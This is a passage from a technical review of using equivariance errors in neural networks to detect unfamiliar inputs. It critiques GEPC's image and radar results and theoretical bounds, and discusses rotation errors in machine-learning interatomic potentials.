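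| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 0.04% | 92.7% |
| Average | | 90.8% | 50.0% | 92.8% |

GEPC averaged 90.8%, two points less than MSMA, which had the best average among the methods that used this diffusion model. The pairs with CelebA's face images raised GEPC's average considerably. On the four pairs without CelebA, GEPC averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.2% for MSMA. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, GEPC was close to chance, and no other method that used this model did much better. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches about 87% on that pair with the softmax baseline, although it has the advantage of training on labeled CIFAR-10 images.

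The column for the deviation alone matters more for the detection idea. With CelebA as the familiar data, an AUROC of 0.03% means faces almost always deviated more than CIFAR-10 images. The two pairs in which CelebA was OOD fit the same pattern. Faces had the largest deviations of all, even though they were the only images the network had trained on.

This probably happened because the faces in CelebA are nearly all upright. The network has learned a lot about upright faces and can use it to remove noise around the eyes and mouth. What it learned doesn't apply when the face is upside down, so the output changes. An airplane is unlike the training data at every angle, so the network may use simple rules about edges and smooth areas that work equally well in any orientation. If so, the test doesn't match the training data, which never required the network to learn equivariance to half-turns.

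GEPC still gets 100% on these pairs because its calibration also flags unusually small deviations. The method therefore detects unusual deviations, which is a weaker idea than expecting unfamiliar inputs to deviate more. An ordinary conformal p-value would be close to 1 for the airplane. A user who doesn't know which direction to expect could compute a second p-value from the calibration scores that are at least as small as the input's, take the lower of the two and double it. Doubling keeps the false-alarm rate under control but makes the detector less sensitive in both directions.

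Using more noise levels did not reliably help. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, going from two noise levels to four lowered the AUROC from 84.1% to 76.9%, although it doubled the number of runs.

### Ships on radar images

Rouzoumka and colleagues also applied a diffusion model trained on LSUN photographs to radar images of the sea. They treated patches of open water as familiar data and patches with a ship or its wake as OOD. Maps of the deviation were mostly dark over open water and bright over ships, which would help a person see why the detector flagged a patch.

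For ships from the same dataset as the water, the reported AUROC was 85.3%, and the reported false-alarm rate was 0% with the threshold set to catch 95% of the ship patches. These numbers can't both be right. With no false alarms at that threshold, 95% of the ship patches would score higher than every patch of water, so the AUROC would have to be at least 95%.

For ships from a second dataset, the AUROC was 100%. But the water images came from the first dataset, so the detector may have detected differences in the radar equipment or processing. The network also hadn't been trained on any radar images, so open water was "familiar" only through calibration. Ships are bright spots on a dark sea, so a detector that only measures brightness would be a useful comparison, but Rouzoumka and colleagues don't report one.

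### Does the theory predict larger deviations?

Rouzoumka and colleagues support their method with an example and two lower bounds on the deviation, but none of these shows that unfamiliar inputs deviate more than familiar ones.

The example uses data from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², for which the ideal score is

s(x) = −(x − μ)/σ².

The transformation g changes the sign of x. Transforming the output back and subtracting the original output gives −2μ/σ², so the squared deviation is 4μ²/σ⁴, which is positive unless the data are centered on zero. Rouzoumka and colleagues conclude that the deviation can detect a shift in the mean that the average size of the score would miss.

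But this compares the ideal scores of two distributions, as if the detector had a separate network for each. A real detector has to compare inputs using one network. The formula for the deviation doesn't contain x, so one network gives the same deviation for every input. Suppose it has learned the ideal score for data with mean 3 and variance 1, which is s(x) = 3 − x. The squared deviation is 36 both for an ordinary input of 3 and for an input of 300, so the AUROC would be 50%.

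In a second example, the deviation does depend on the input. The example uses two-dimensional data with a variance of 1 in one direction and 4 in the other, and tests quarter-turns. The squared deviation is 0.5625 times the squared distance from the center, so the deviation grows as inputs become more extreme, but the score grows at the same rate. The ratio of the squared deviation to the squared size of the score is 1.06 at both (1, 1) and (10, 10). GEPC's standard version uses this ratio, so it would not distinguish the two points, even though the second is ten times as far from the center.

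One of the lower bounds, Proposition 4.3, concerns inputs far from the data that the network trained on. Let d be the distance from an input x to the nearest typical training input, π(x). The proposition makes two main assumptions:

- The score changes by at most L·d between π(x) and x.
- At a large enough distance, the score at x pulls back towards π(x) by at least m·d more than the score at π(x) does, for some positive m.

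It then claims that the average squared deviation at x is at least

((m − L)·d − ρ)²,

where ρ is the square root of the average squared deviation at π(x). If ρ is small, this would mean that the deviation has to grow with distance.

The assumptions don't support this. The increase in the pull is part of the total change in the score, so m·d can't be larger than L·d, and (m − L)·d is never positive. The proof correctly shows that the unsquared deviation is at least (m − L)·d − ρ, but this bound is trivial because a deviation is never negative. The proof then squares both sides, which is not valid when one side is negative (5 is greater than −10, but 25 is not greater than 100).

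The score s(x) = −x, with zero as the only typical training input, shows that the claim itself is false. This score changes by d over a distance of d, so L = 1, and the second assumption holds with m = 1/2. The proposition then implies a squared deviation of at least d²/4, or 25 at a distance of 10. But −x is exactly equivariant to every rotation and flip, so the deviation is zero everywhere. Strangely, the formula also guarantees a larger deviation when the pull is weaker. These errors are in the version dated February 19, 2026.

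The other lower bound concerns the average deviation over a whole test distribution. It compares the network's score with the ideal score for that distribution, and as printed it is also false, because it leaves out the step that transforms the output back. For example, if the test data have mean 0 and variance 1 and the network's score is −2x, the bound gives an average squared deviation of at least 2 for changes of sign, but the true value is zero. Restoring the missing step fixes the inequality but doesn't make it useful for detection, because an exactly equivariant network has no deviation on any test data, however asymmetrical, and the corrected bound is then zero as well.

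Rouzoumka and colleagues also correctly prove an upper bound: the average squared deviation at x is at most twice its value at π(x), plus 8L²d². This bound allows unfamiliar inputs to deviate more, but nothing in the theory implies that they will.

### Forces on atoms

Chemists and materials scientists simulate how atoms move by repeatedly calculating the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations are accurate but slow, so researchers train networks, called machine-learning interatomic potentials, to predict their results from the positions of the atoms.

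In atomic simulations, if all the atoms rotate together, every force should rotate with them and keep its size. Many networks that predict these forces have this property built in, while others have to learn it from data. The benchmark *MLIP Arena* (2025) measured how well they learned it. It rotated the forces predicted for each structure, compared them with the forces predicted for the rotated structure, and averaged the absolute differences over the three directions in space. For example, if a quarter-turn should change a force of 2 units east into 2 units north, but the model predicts 1.9 units north and 0.1 east, the errors are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and their average is 0.067.

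The test used 500 randomly chosen materials from MPTrj, a dataset of inorganic solids, with ten random axes and five angles from 30 to 180 degrees. To measure how unusual each structure was, *MLIP Arena* compared the surroundings of its atoms with those in the dataset:

surprise = −ln(average similarity to the surroundings in the dataset).

An average similarity of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and an average similarity of 0.001 gives 6.9.

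Two of the models, ORB and ORBv2, had no built-in equivariance to rotation. In both, the rotation error rose with the surprise. *MLIP Arena* calls the correlation strong but gives no coefficient. The other models tested, including MACE-MP, MatterSim and SevenNet, had built-in equivariance and no rotation error on any structure.

The detection idea predicts this pattern, which appears here in data very different from photographs. But ORB and ORBv2 had both been trained on MPTrj, so the surprising structures were rare examples of familiar data. Azulay and Weiss's result on unusual ImageNet photographs has the same limitation. The trend also comes from averages over ten groups of structures. Individual structures in different groups may overlap a lot, and no AUROC is available.

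The size of the forces may explain part of the trend. If a model's rotation error is always 5% of the force, it will be 0.05 for a force of 1 unit and 0.20 for a force of 4 units. Unusual structures may have larger forces because their atoms are further from a stable arrangement. Dividing the error by the size of the forces would show how much of the trend remains.

*MLIP Arena* found a similar pattern for another law of physics, the conservation of energy. A simulation of atoms that exchange no heat with their surroundings should keep its total energy constant. Models that calculate forces from the slope of a predicted energy largely do this by design, and their energy errors showed little relationship with surprise. Models that predict forces directly, such as ORB, conserved energy less well on more surprising structures. Their simulations also moved towards increasingly surprising structures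 over time.

The rotation error would be useful if it indicated that the predicted forces were wrong. *MLIP Arena* compared the predictions with quantum-mechanical results and found that force errors increased with the level of surprise in all the models plotted, including those with built-in equivariance. A large rotation error might therefore be used to detect inaccurate forces in ORB without a quantum-mechanical calculation. MACE-MP's rotation error stayed at zero as its forces became less accurate, so it could not be used this way.

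### A small rotation error doesn't mean an accurate model

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 models against 14 properties that correct forces and energies must have. For rotation, they used clusters of 13 atoms and eight random rotations, and turned the errors into a score:

rotation score = exp(−(energy error / 0.001 + force error / 0.001)),

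with the energy error in electronvolts (eV) and the force error in eV per ångström. A perfect model scores 1. Most models with built-in equivariance scored above 0.98, and the ORB models scored 0.000. The scale is strict, since a force error of only 0.01 is enough to bring the score down to 0.00005.

They also scored the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for the force between two atoms that depends only on their distance. It passed the rotation test perfectly, because rotating the atoms doesn't change the distances between them. Hänseroth and Dreßler point out that it is still a poor description of any real material. The ORB models reportedly predict forces with close to quantum-mechanical accuracy on standard tests, so the Lennard-Jones potential has a smaller rotation error than the ORB models even though it is much less accurate.

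This doesn't rule out using the rotation error for detection, because the test compares different models on the same inputs, while a detector only has to compare different inputs to one model. ORB's error may still be larger on the structures it predicts poorly. But a user can't take a small rotation error as evidence that a model's predictions are right, or use it to choose between models.

Another experiment by Hänseroth and Dreßler shows what built-in equivariance can hide. They trained a small MACE model further on 572 quantum-mechanical results for molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms, using three methods. The method that let all the weights change freely gave the lowest force error on new examples of the same material, at 0.055 eV per ångström, compared with 0.060 and 0.151 for the other two.

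They then used the models to simulate a crystal made of rings of eight sulfur atoms, which is chemically related but was not in the additional training data. The original model and the two more restricted versions completed 10,000 steps at 300 kelvin. The freely trained version heated up to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and broke down completely at step 140. Its rotation error stayed at the level of rounding error, because further training couldn't change a symmetry that the architecture guarantees. The model did fail other tests, including one that checks whether the energy that three atoms share, beyond the energy of each pair, fades to zero as one atom moves away.

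For some models, a detector could use a symmetry that isn't built in. DPA-4-Pro has built-in equivariance to rotation and scored 0.994 on the rotation test. It scored only 0.035 when Hänseroth and Dreßler tested whether its predicted stress stayed the same, as it should, for a crystal and its mirror-image counterpart. Mirror images could therefore provide a signal for this model where rotations can't, but nobody has yet tested whether the mirror error grows on unfamiliar materials. Hänseroth and Dreßler measured it on one artificial crystal structure, built from ten different elements in turn.
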